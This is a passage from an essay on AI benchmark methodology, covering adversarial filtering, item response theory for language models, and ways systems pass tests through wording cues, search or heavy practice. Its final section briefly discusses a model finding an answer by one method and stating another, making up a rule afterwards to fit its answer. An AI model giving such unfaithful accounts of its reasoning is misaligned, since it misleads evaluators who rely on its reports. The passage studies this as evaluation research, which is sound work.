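3. Pick 10,000 questions at random and train a simple classifier to predict from the embedding whether the first or the second option is right. Then let it predict the answers to all the other questions.
4. Do this 64 times with different random samples. A question's score is the share of correct predictions from classifiers that did not train on it. If 50 classifiers predict the answer and 45 get it right, the score is 0.9.
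5. Remove the 500 questions with the highest scores, but only those that score at least 0.75.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with the remaining questions until a round removes fewer than 500.

Filtering with AFLite left 12,282 questions. In one pair that AFLite flagged, a monkey loved playing with some balls but ignored some blocks because he found them "exciting" in one version and "dull" in the other. The positive word refers to the toy he loved and the negative word to the one he ignored. Many questions had this structure, so a classifier could learn to match positive with positive. AFLite kept a question about whether Robert, who woke at nine, or Samuel, who woke at six, had less time to get ready for school.

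It is debatable whether the monkey sentence contains a shortcut. People presumably resolve it by knowing that animals play with things they find exciting, which is the kind of common sense the test is meant to measure. AFLite cannot distinguish this knowledge from a shortcut. Its classifiers are simple, but they use embeddings from a RoBERTa model already trained on 5,000 similar questions, and those embeddings may encode common sense the model has learned. AFLite may therefore remove some questions that RoBERTa answers through common sense rather than a shortcut.

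AFLite also weakens the protection the pairs provided. It often removes one sentence of a pair and keeps the other, so a program that always follows the same cue no longer has to get one of the two wrong. Sakaguchi and colleagues say that about a third of the remaining questions are unpaired, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts the share at slightly more than half and adds that many of the sentences are not proper Winograd schemas.

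When WinoGrande was released in 2019, people scored 94.0% and the best model scored 79.1%. The human figure is based on a majority vote of three workers per question, which usually gives a higher score than averaging their individual results. Three people who are each right 85% of the time and make mistakes independently would reach 94% by voting. The best model was RoBERTa, whose embeddings were used in the filter, so a different model of equal ability might have scored higher.

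These scores are out of date. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 83.7% for Google's Gemma 2 27B and 87.5% for GPT-4. The scores come mostly from a public part of the test, because the answers to the rest are secret. Those models date from 2024 and 2023, so current ones may well have closed the remaining gap. On BIG-Bench Hard, leading models had passed 90% by early 2025.

### Held-out models on ARCH-B

If a filter only selected questions that exploit quirks of the screening models, other models should find those questions no harder than the rest. Parikh and García del Castillo y López (2026) checked this in *ARCH-B*, using a test of architectural images. A typical question shows a building's floor plan and asks which of four photographs shows the same building. They generated 2,200 candidates and gave them to four screening models: Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Pixtral Large and GPT-4.1. They then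 reviewed the 1,013 questions that at most two of the four had solved, and kept 354 for the test.

They then grouped these questions by how many screening models had solved them and looked at the scores of the 22 other models they tested:

| Screening models that solved the question | Number of questions | Average score of the other models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 28.65% |
| One | 77 | 41.38% |
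| Two | 244 | 59.02% |

Guessing would score 25%. Questions that the screening models had got wrong were clearly harder for the other models too, which is good evidence that the filter found difficulty that many models share. Parikh and García del Castillo y López conclude that the trend reflects shared difficulty "rather than reflecting model-specific weaknesses". But a question can be hard for every model and still be especially hard for the ones that screened it. Measuring that extra difficulty would require comparing the screening models with equally capable models that weren't used for screening, both before and after the filtering. The other models here also include newer ones from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, which made three of the four screening models, and these newer models may have inherited some of the same weaknesses.

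In this case the penalty was probably modest. GPT-4.1 came fourth of 25 on the finished test and Gemini 2.5 Pro came eighth. During screening, the four models together gave 565 right answers to the 354 questions. In the final evaluation, three of them alone gave 645. Either the models' answers vary a lot from run to run or the conditions had changed, but either way a model that failed a question once could still get it right later.

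The AI filter also did not put people ahead. Adults recruited online averaged 35.35%, far below the best model's 83.90%. Two researchers had judged every question solvable, but they did not require a panel of ordinary people to solve it. To guarantee that people outscore AI systems, a test must keep only questions that AI systems fail and ordinary people solve.

### Unstable rankings and disputed answers

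Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied the penalty directly in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They filtered each of four existing language tests with AFLite 18 times, using a different model's embeddings each time. Then they scored all 18 models on every filtered version.

Filtering with stronger models made the tests harder for nearly every model. On one test, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering. After filtering with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. The scores were so close together that a few questions could change a model's rank, and the ranking varied with the choice of filter.

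Phang and colleagues also found that almost every model fell several places in the ranking when they used it to select the questions, and none rose. They saw signs of the same effect in *Adversarial NLI* (2019), for which people wrote questions to fool a particular model while making sure that another person would get them right. RoBERTa scored well below chance in the two rounds written to fool it, while most other models scored around chance. That comparison covers too few models to support a firm conclusion.

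Their most worrying result for human-baseline items is that the stronger the filtering model, the less people agreed on the questions that remained. This result comes from two of the tests, which included answers from five crowd workers per question. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the questions with less agreement were difficult, ambiguous or wrongly marked.

Keeping only the questions that a model fails can raise the share of faulty ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate questions are faulty, and the filtering model gets 90% of the sound questions and half of the faulty ones right. It fails 95 sound and 25 faulty questions, so the faulty share rises from 5% to 21%. If the model instead gets 98% of the sound questions right, it fails only 19 of them, and more than half of the resulting test is faulty. Applying a strict threshold for human accuracy before this filtering therefore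 matters more as the filtering models improve.

Other tests show how much faulty items can affect scores. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) removed the tasks that an automated audit had flagged in five tests of AI agents. Models' average score rose by about 13 percentage points on one test and by several points on some of the others.

Newer findings on how item selection affects model rankings are mixed. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) made its selection rule stricter in steps and found that the order of the models hardly changed. However, its questions test for social bias, and Phang and colleagues varied the model used to select items rather than the strictness of the rule.

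Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, rewrote the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard until two Google models scored below 70% on each. Most of the difficulty carried over to other models, but they concede that comparing those models with the two Google models may not be fair. One task asks whether a logical expression such as "(not True) or False" is true. Making the expressions longer didn't make the task harder, because one of the Google models wrote a line of code to evaluate them. They then replaced some instances of "True" with sentences like "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", which code cannot evaluate. They note that if the model had not used code, they might have stopped earlier, with a task that was too easy for any model that did use it.

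### The case for filtering

Bowman and Dahl accept that adversarial filtering can remove questions that models can answer from trivial cues. In WinoGrande, models that saw only the words around the blank scored between 50% and 52%, no better than guessing, although *Back to Square One* (2021) says it is unclear how free of cues the test is. Phang and colleagues cite later work on AFLite in which models trained on filtered questions did better on other tests. This suggests that training on the removed questions had given models habits that worked only on the original test.

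The other argument for filtering is efficiency, since a filter concentrates the test on questions that models still fail. Once models solve 98% of the candidate questions, nearly every question gives the same result for every model. According to Bowman and Dahl, a few thousand questions are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many.

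Bowman and Dahl point out that filtering out the items a model answers correctly can remove whole skills that the task requires but that the model already has. The test then no longer covers everything it is named after, and a later model that lacked one of those skills would lose no marks for it. This makes a filtered test better suited to finding remaining weaknesses than to measuring general reasoning, which requires the easy questions too.

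### Scoring models that took no part

The usual remedy is to judge the test with models that were not used to select its items. Phang and colleagues recommend evaluating a wide range of models and excluding those used for selection when measuring the test's difficulty. The remaining models should preferably come from other developers, because a successor to a model used for selection may repeat its mistakes. Kazemi and colleagues expect the problem to fade as newer versions replace the models they used, but it will fade only to the extent that the new versions make different mistakes.

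Filtering with several models at once spreads the penalty more evenly across them, as Phang and colleagues suggest, but it takes more compute and doesn't resolve disputed answers.

Testing models that took no part in the selection makes comparisons between models fairer, but it can still exaggerate the gap between models and people. In the example with two equally good models, B wasn't used to select the questions, yet it scored 50% on the filtered questions and 70% on all the candidates. If people could solve all 1,000 questions, B's true gap would be 30 points, but the filtered test would show 50. Designers could correct this by also testing people and models on a random sample of the candidates from before the AI filter, and reporting both scores.

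## Item statistics: how well an item separates one system from another

An AI filter sorts items by whether particular models fail them. If several systems have taken the whole test, designers can also check whether the systems that pass an item are the ones that do well on the other items.

In this invented example, six systems, A to F, take a 40-item test. The table shows their results on four of the items, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The number after each letter is the system's score on the other 36 items.

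| Item | A (30) | B (26) | C (22) | D (18) | E (14) | F (10) | Solve rate | Variance | Correlation with the other 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | undefined |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.68 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

If *p* is the solve rate, the variance, *p*(1 − *p*), measures how much the results differ. It is zero if every system gets the same result and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half of them pass. The correlation is:

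*r* = [(*M*₁ − *M*₀) ÷ *s*] × √(*p*(1 − *p*))

*M*₁ is the average score on the rest of the test among systems that pass the item, *M*₀ is the average among those that fail it, and *s* is the standard deviation of all the scores. These scores exclude the item itself because every item correlates perfectly with itself.

Item 1 does not separate these six systems, although it might separate weaker ones. Item 2 separates the top three from the bottom three. The weaker systems do better on item 3, so its official answer may be wrong, or something in it may mislead the stronger systems. An altered version of a famous puzzle could have this effect if stronger systems remember the original better.

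With only six systems, item 3's low correlation could also be due to chance. If its three passes were spread across the systems at random, the correlation would be this low one time in ten.

Wrong official answers are a common cause of negative correlations in real tests. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 items. Among the 100 items with the lowest correlations, 98% of those with a clear answer had a wrong official answer. One flagged item asked which of two replies was better, and the official answer was the reply claiming that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings. GPT-5.4 decided which official answers were wrong by weighing the judgements of several strong models, so the audit would probably count some of those models' shared mistakes as labelling errors.

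### Separating difficulty from discrimination

On items 2 and 4, every system that passes ranks above every system that fails. On both items, the systems that pass score 12 points more on the rest of the test than those that fail. Item 4 has a lower correlation only because fewer systems pass it, so the correlation depends on both how hard an item is and how well it separates systems.

Item response theory treats these as two properties. Its two-parameter model gives the probability of a right answer as:

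*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

The test-taker's ability is *θ*. The item's difficulty, *b*, is the ability at which a test-taker has a 50% chance of passing. The item's discrimination, *a*, determines how steeply that chance rises around *b*. If *a* is 1.5, the chance rises from 18% at one unit below *b* to 82% at one unit above. If *a* is 0.5, it rises only from 38% to 62%.

Ability has no natural unit, so researchers often set the average test-taker's ability at 0 and the standard deviation at 1. They then estimate the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best fit the results. Two systems with the same number of right answers can receive different ability estimates, because a right answer counts for more on an item with high discrimination.

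The model also shows how much an item contributes to measuring a particular test-taker. This quantity is called information:

*I* = *a*²*P*(1 − *P*)

An item gives the most information when the outcome is least certain. For an item with *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0, a test-taker at *θ* = 0 has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and the information is 2.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.56. A test-taker at *θ* = 3 has a 98.9% chance, and the information is 2.25 × 0.989 × 0.011 = 0.024. It takes 23 such items to measure the second test-taker as precisely as one item measures the first.

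The information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. Fifty of these items would give a standard error of 0.19 for the first test-taker and 0.90 for the second, which is almost as large as the typical difference between test-takers.

### Items that nearly everyone solves

Suppose people have an average ability of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and an item has *a* = 1.5 and *b* = −3. The table puts people and AI systems on the same scale, which may not be valid.

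| Test-taker | Ability | Chance of passing | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak system | −4 | 18% | 0.34 |
| Better system | −3 | 50% | 0.56 |
| Still better system | −2 | 82% | 0.34 |
| Average person, or equally able system | 0 | 98.9% | 0.024 |
| Person one standard deviation above average | 1 | 99.8% | 0.006 |

This item is very good at separating the weakest system from the one two units above it. It hardly separates the two people, who would fail it about once in 90 tries and once in 400 tries. It also hardly separates systems that are at least as able as the average person.

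An item can therefore be an excellent test of whether systems have reached the human level and still be useless for comparing people. Psychologists would validate an item by checking whether the people who solve it also do well on other tests. This is hard when 99% of people solve the item, because their results barely vary. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) makes the same point about whole tests, which correlate only if their items vary enough in difficulty to produce differences between people. ARC-AGI-3's public games, which players often failed to finish, would suit this kind of validation much better than items that pass an 80% threshold.

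Items that every system fails can't separate one system from another, and neither can items that every system passes. ARC-AGI-3 could barely rank the leading systems at launch, when they all scored close to zero. It can also barely separate systems that score close to 100%, as GPT-6 Astra did with OpenAI's memory features.

### Language models as test-takers

*Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) applied item response theory to AI, with AI systems as the test-takers and problems such as video games as the items. Researchers have since applied the method to language models. In *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2026), Zhou, Huang and colleagues applied a variant to 41,871 items from 11 tests and found varied shortcomings in how well the tests measure.

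Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted the two-parameter model to the results of 102 language models on six tests, including WinoGrande. They then used the fitted values for adaptive testing, in which each system gets different items:

1. Start with a provisional estimate of the system's ability.
2. Give it the item with the most information at that ability.
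3. Re-estimate the ability from all the answers so far.
4. Repeat until the system has answered a set number of items or the estimate is precise enough.

They tried this on partly trained versions of six other models and checked how well the results predicted each version's rank on a second test of the same ability. With ten items per test, predictions from adaptive testing were off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for predictions from the share of right answers on ten random items. Adaptive testing helps less when the test is longer. With 500 items, the errors were 8.3 and 9.1 places.

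Adaptive selection avoided faulty items, which tend to have low discrimination. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 academic subjects, a random set of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, while an adaptively selected set contained 0.01.

Adaptive testing delays the ceiling but does not remove it. If none of the 102 models solved an item, their results don't show how hard it is, so all such items get the same maximum difficulty. A new system that is better than all 102 would quickly reach these items, and the test could not choose sensibly between them. Hofmann and colleagues recommend refitting regularly with newer models.

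*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), on testing an AI agent as its developers change it, notes that the pass rate on adaptively chosen questions may differ from the pass rate on the full test. The method keeps choosing questions that the system has about an even chance of passing, so a weak system and a strong one might both pass half of theirs. Comparing that percentage with a human baseline from the full test would be meaningless. Researchers would have to compare estimated abilities instead, which requires results from people on the same items.

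### Few systems, many of them related

Tests for people tend to have thousands of test-takers, whereas AI tests have many more items and far fewer systems. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted the two-parameter model to 192 language models and eight safety tests with 5,255 items. They explain how the estimates can fail when few systems take a test. If an item splits the systems perfectly, as items 2 and 4 do in the invented table, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimate of *a* grows without limit. If every system passes, as with item 1, the estimate of *b* falls without limit.

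To check how reliable the estimates were, the researchers repeatedly split the models into two halves, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and measured the same items' discrimination in the other. On two of the tests, the items kept only 28% and 38% of their discrimination. This is the same regression to the mean that inflates the scores of a filtering panel. When the researchers added prior assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values, the items kept 68% and 76%.

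Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, compared four fitting methods under 18,000 simulated conditions. The classical methods could become infeasible on large tests. The faster methods could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or the models' abilities were unusually distributed, for example in clusters.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) is more optimistic. It estimated item difficulties from only 12 models, then re-estimated them with each model left out in turn. The new estimates correlated with the originals at 0.97 or more on average. But each new set used 11 of the same 12 models, so the check shows only that no single model determined the results. A different set of 12 might still have produced quite different estimates.

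Difficulty is easier to estimate than discrimination. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared estimates for the same items in different languages. Difficulty was moderately consistent, with an average correlation of 0.48 on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems. An item's rank for discrimination typically varied by about 67 places from language to language, close to the 72 or so expected if the rankings were unrelated.

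Adding more models improves item statistics only if the models are different enough. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, combined 6,544 model entries from two MMLU leaderboards, but caution that this is not the number of independently developed model families. In one subject, models derived from Mistral's formed a separate band, and their estimated abilities differed from those of other models with the same average result. If half the test-takers descend from one model and share its weaknesses, an item's estimated difficulty and discrimination partly reflect that family.

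One remedy is to leave out near-duplicate models. The audit of mislabelled items used 114 models, chosen so that no two had patterns of right and wrong answers that correlated at 0.8 or more. Another remedy is to keep related models but treat each family as a unit when calculating uncertainty. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) did this with 53 models from 31 families in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*.

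A model may pass an item on one run and fail it on the next, so running it several times gives a better estimate of its chance of passing. But as Takayama and Shimizu point out, the extra runs do not add independent test-takers. In their simulations, the error in the item estimates was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of distinct models, so halving the error took four times as many models. A researcher who ran six systems five times each and counted the runs as 30 test-takers could understate the error by a factor of up to 2.2.

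The two-parameter model also assumes that a more capable system is more likely to answer every item correctly. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) objects that models can differ systematically in which items favour them. Researchers can estimate several abilities at once, as *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) does, but this requires more data. Hofmann and colleagues tried estimating several abilities and got worse results than with a single ability per test.

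### When the whole test shares a cue

Even with thousands of independent systems, high discrimination would show only that systems that pass an item also tend to do well on the rest of the test. If systems can pass most of the test by using a narrow cue, the items that best separate systems that use the cue from those that don't will have the highest discrimination.

Suppose a test has 40 questions like Davis's, each asking whether an odd scenario is possible. The answer is no for 36, such as whether you can get a tomato inside a whole watermelon without cutting the watermelon, and yes for four, such as whether you can put the tomato on top. Half the systems have learned to answer no every time and score 90%. The other half work through each question and get 70% of each kind right.

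The systems that always say no now appear to be the most able. Each question whose answer is no correlates at about 0.4 with the rest of the test, and each question whose answer is yes correlates at about −0.7. Under the two-parameter model, the habit of saying no would count as ability, and an adaptive test would avoid the yes questions. A designer who removed every item with a negative correlation would remove the only four that expose the cue.

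*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) lists lopsided answer keys like this one, along with formatting and contamination, among the things besides ability that can affect scores. Formatting can matter for whole tests too. Desai and colleagues found that results from some tests with the same design agreed more closely than results from tests meant to measure the same ability.

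Low discrimination is equally ambiguous. In Takayama and Shimizu's analysis, the average discrimination of MMLU questions was highest in high school government and politics (1.93) and lowest in high school mathematics (0.16). Of the 270 mathematics questions, 121 did not separate the models at all. The mathematics questions probably demand more reasoning than the politics questions, but they were hard for these models, many of which may have been guessing. Stronger models might have produced the opposite result.

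A human baseline helps explain a negative correlation between an item and the total score because it is evidence from outside the group of systems. If 95% of people say that a tomato can sit on top of a watermelon and the top-scoring systems say it cannot, the answer key is probably right and the systems are wrong. Without the human answers, the negative correlation would look like a labelling error.

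### Rating what an item demands

Every statistic described so far depends on which systems took the test. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) instead rate each item by what it requires. They use high jumping as an analogy. Knowing that an athlete cleared 85% of their jumps tells us little unless we also know the heights of the bars, but if we know that the athlete reliably clears two metres, we can predict that they will fail at three.

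Prunty and colleagues chose 18 capabilities, including working memory and the ability to reason about what others think, and wrote a scale for each. An item at level 0 does not require the capability, an item at level 1 makes a demand that most adults would meet, and an item at level 5 makes one that only a small minority would. A language model applies the scales to items from existing tests, a method taken from *General Scales*. The level at which a system starts to fail on each scale gives an estimate of that capability, and the 18 estimates form the system's profile.

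Profiles of six AI systems showed that results varied more between capabilities than between model families. A single score would hide this variation. A profile could also help explain why a system fails a human-baseline item. If a system fails a game rated high for working memory but passes similar games with lower ratings, the cause may be limited working memory rather than an inability to work out the rules.

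Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that using a language model to rate items for testing language models may seem circular. They reply that the rating model only applies definitions that human experts wrote. This answers the worry that a model might set its own standards, but a rating still describes the intended way of solving an item. For example, if the answer to every absurd question is no, a rater could mark each one as requiring knowledge of objects and space, and a system that always said no would get credit for that knowledge.

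The levels are also uncertain, because Prunty and colleagues based them on intuition about how many people have each capability. Human solve rates could test that intuition. If an item has no rating above level 1 and only 40% of adults solve it, either the ratings are too low or the item demands something the 18 scales do not cover.

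## How systems pass through narrow cues, and how this is detected

A rating of what an item demands describes the solution its designer intended. AI systems have often reached the right answer in other ways, such as by using a cue in the wording, searching exhaustively or training heavily on similar items. No single check detects all of these methods.

### Cues in the wording

Levesque and colleagues expected that writing Winograd schemas in pairs would defeat any trick based on word order or other features of the words. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) concludes that they were wrong, at least about their own schemas. The systems that reached about 90% used language models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which researchers had trained on huge amounts of text and then trained further on similar pronoun questions. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*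 reports that models with this extra training did better than the same models without it.

The 2020 review doesn't treat this success as proof of common sense. The systems could work out what pronouns referred to in short passages, but they might have done it using word patterns too subtle for anyone to anticipate.

One way to look for such patterns is to hide the part of an item that a person would need. For example, one WinoGrande question is about Robert, who woke at nine, and Samuel, who woke at six. With both names deleted from the sentence, nobody can tell which of them had less time to get ready for school. *Back to Square One* deleted the candidates in this way and had a model choose between them anyway. It counted a pair of sentences as solved only if the model got both right, so guessing would solve 25% of pairs.

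The model still solved 40% of the original Winograd pairs when the candidates were removed from the sentence. Luck can hardly explain this, since 40% is about four standard errors above guessing for a set of 136 pairs. The model solved 34% when given only part of each sentence. On WinoGrande, the figures were 31% and 22%, so that test seems to contain fewer cues, presumably because of AFLite.

This check can show that a test contains a cue and roughly how much the cue can raise scores, but not that a model relies on the cue when the whole sentence is available. It also misses any cue that only the whole sentence contains.

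Requiring a model to get both sentences of a pair right is a useful check on complete items too, because a model that ignores the special word fails every pair. Under this rule, RoBERTa's score fell by about 10 points on the original schemas and 13 on WinoGrande. Random mistakes alone would cause some fall, since a model that gets 10% of sentences wrong at random gets both sentences right only 81% of the time, nine points lower. Stronger evidence comes from leaving out WinoGrande's unpaired sentences, which lowered RoBERTa's ordinary per-sentence score by almost seven points. Those sentences, whose partners had been removed, were apparently easier and may contain more cues.

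Another check is to reword an item in ways that should make no difference to a solver who understands it. *WinoWhat* cites earlier work in which models' answers to Winograd schemas sometimes changed when the tense or gender was changed or a word was replaced with a synonym.

### Search

Nearly half of ARC-AGI-1's hidden puzzles were solved by at least one entry in the 2020 competition, mostly through brute-force search. According to *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023), the winning program's programmer wrote 142 grid operations by hand, such as one that splits a grid into objects and background, and the program tried chains of them on the demonstrations.

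With 142 operations there are about 20,000 possible chains of two, 2.9 million of three and 407 million of four. A computer can try the short ones quickly, and the program also used rules of thumb to narrow the search. This takes little reasoning from the program, though the programmer needed some to guess which operations the hidden puzzles would need.

Designers can check for this route by running a search program on their items. Chollet and colleagues wanted ARC-AGI-2 to be harder to brute-force, and many of its puzzles need more steps, which multiplies the number of chains a search must try. The 2020 winner scored 17.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2. This drop alone shows only that the new puzzles are harder. OpenAI's o3 fell just as steeply, from 53.0% to 3.0%, and Chollet and colleagues treat any score below 5% on ARC-AGI-2 as little more than noise.

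The average person solved 60% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles in two tries, and people got 66% of ARC-AGI-2's test inputs right. The two groups worked under different conditions, but nothing suggests that human performance fell tenfold. Search therefore became much less effective on puzzles that people could still solve. This also counts against o3, because whatever it was doing on ARC-AGI-1 mostly failed to carry over to ARC-AGI-2.

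Kim and Kim (2026) point out in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* that searching for an answer by trying and refining candidate solutions can be part of reasoning. They worry that a right answer looks the same whether a system found a rule it could use elsewhere or just generated enough candidates for one to fit. They want developers to report how much searching and sampling a system did.

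The preview version of o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated cost of $200 per puzzle and 88% at $20,000. The extra 12 points may have come from better ideas or from a hundred times as many chances to find one. Kim and Kim acknowledge that reporting the cost reveals this question but doesn't answer it.

ARC-AGI-3's scoring penalises extra actions but not extra thinking, so a system that has worked out a game's rules can still search through thousands of imagined moves before making one. People also plan ahead, but they can't consider nearly as many moves.

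### Dense practice

A system can also practise on so many similar items that a new one is hardly new. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could do this without ever seeing the hidden puzzles:

1. Ask a model to invent puzzles in the ARC format.
2. Have it solve them.
3. Check the answers automatically.
4. Train the model on the reasoning that led to right answers.
5. Repeat, if necessary for millions of puzzles.

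If the practice puzzles cover the range of possible puzzles densely enough, every hidden puzzle will resemble several that the model has already solved. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

The foundation's published evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation's prompt presents grids as numbers and mentions neither ARC-AGI nor colours, but in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which are the colours those numbers stand for in ARC. This is strong evidence that the training data contained ARC material. It is much weaker evidence of dense practice, because the public puzzles have been online since 2019 and a model could have learned the colour code from them alone. It also does not show how much of the model's score came from practice.

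Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, show more clearly what practice can do. They wrote a program that generates ARC-style puzzles with any number of examples, and used it to make 1,600 puzzles with ten test inputs each. They then trained a small neural network from scratch on only the demonstrations. With three demonstrations per puzzle, the network got 17.6% of the test inputs right and solved all ten inputs for 2% of the puzzles. With 24, it got 77.4% right and solved all ten for 58.3%. That was better than any of the large reasoning models they tested, although the network had only about 18 million parameters and could do nothing else.

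The network practised on the same rules that the test used. A developer inventing puzzles to prepare for a hidden test set couldn't match its rules that closely. Still, the result shows that a solver that has seen enough examples can score high on ARC-style grids without broad abilities.

Another check is to change something that should matter only to a system that has practised on the standard format. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, replaced the ten digits that represent colours with ten symbols, such as "!" for 0 and "?" for 1. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 twice on each version of the public evaluation puzzles:

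| Puzzles | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

Beger and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and conclude that the model has come to rely too heavily on the usual digits. That is plausible, but language models may handle grids of digits better than grids of punctuation for reasons unrelated to ARC. Shuffling the digits, so that 3 no longer stands for green, would distinguish between the two explanations. On ARC-AGI-1, the model kept about four-fifths of its score, so dependence on the digits explains only a small part of its success there.

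The foundation's remedy is to make hidden items differ in kind from anything public. This departs from ARC-AGI-2, whose designers wanted results on one evaluation set to predict results on the others, so they balanced the public and hidden sets until average human accuracy differed by at most one percentage point. The two aims are compatible if the sets are equally hard for people but require different rules. A system that then does much better on the public set has probably benefited from practice, since the human results rule out a general difference in difficulty.

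### The right answer by an unintended rule

Even on a new puzzle, a solver can find a rule that fits the demonstrations but isn't the one the designer intended. Moskvichev and colleagues built the ConceptARC test to expose this. They chose 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside", and wrote ten puzzles by hand for each, with three test inputs per puzzle.

The puzzles for a concept differ a good deal. In one puzzle about sameness, the solver keeps only the objects with the same shape. Another involves lines that run in the same direction, and in a third, the solver checks whether the two halves of a grid are identical. Moskvichev and colleagues argue that a system that solves most of the puzzles for a concept probably has that concept, whereas a system that solves one puzzle may have solved it some other way.

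They tested 415 people, who had three tries at each test input. On average across the 16 concepts, people got 91% right, the search program that won the 2020 competition got 51%, and GPT-4 got 19%. The search program did best on extending lines to the edge of the grid (77%) and worst on copying (23%), while people scored above 80% on every concept. One would expect such uneven scores from a program whose fixed set of operations suits some concepts better than others.

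By 2025, the best models scored about as well as people, so total scores were no longer very informative. Beger and colleagues therefore asked models to state the rule as well as produce the grid. They tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on all 480 test inputs, with one try each. For the human comparison, they used rules that participants in the original ConceptARC study had written after solving a puzzle.

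The researchers sorted the rules by hand into three groups. Intended rules captured the concept the designers were testing, unintended rules fit the demonstrations without capturing that concept, and incorrect rules did not fit the demonstrations. Four team members independently classified 192 of the rules, and each pair agreed on an average of 85% of them.

In one puzzle, the solver must remove the top and bottom objects from a set of several. Claude gave this rule, but Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. Gemini's rule happened to fit every demonstration but gave the wrong answer for the test input. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the values that appeared least often and take the second smallest of them, which happened to give the right answer.

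The table shows the results when the models received the grids as text and could run code:

| Solver | Answers right | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Could not classify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

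The four columns on the right show shares of each solver's correct answers. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 7% of people's. Beger and colleagues conclude that judging a model by accuracy alone can substantially overestimate its ability to reason abstractly.

The gap between models and people is less certain than these figures suggest. People's explanations were often missing or too vague to classify. If the rule was unintended or incorrect in every such case, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since some people presumably understood the puzzle but didn't bother to explain it. Leaving out the unclassified rules gives 9%. People also saw coloured pictures, so they could not have sorted colours by number. Beger and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether people given grids of digits would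 take the same shortcuts.

An unintended rule isn't necessarily a failure of reasoning either. If two rules fit all the demonstrations, nothing in the puzzle makes one of them wrong, and Beger and colleagues don't treat unintended rules as errors. Unlike a system that recalls a pattern from training, one that invents a complicated rule on the spot has still solved a new problem. But it lacks a preference for the rules that people find natural, which are more likely to hold when the size, colour or position of the objects changes.

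### Whether the stated rule is the one used

A model might also find the answer by one method and describe another. Beger and colleagues compared each stated rule with the grid the model produced. When the grids were presented as text, the two matched in 92% to 98% of the cases they could judge. This is reassuring, particularly for wrong answers, because a model that states a mistaken rule and draws exactly the grid it implies was probably following that rule. The match is weaker evidence for right answers, because a model that found the grid by some other means could easily make up a rule to fit it afterwards.

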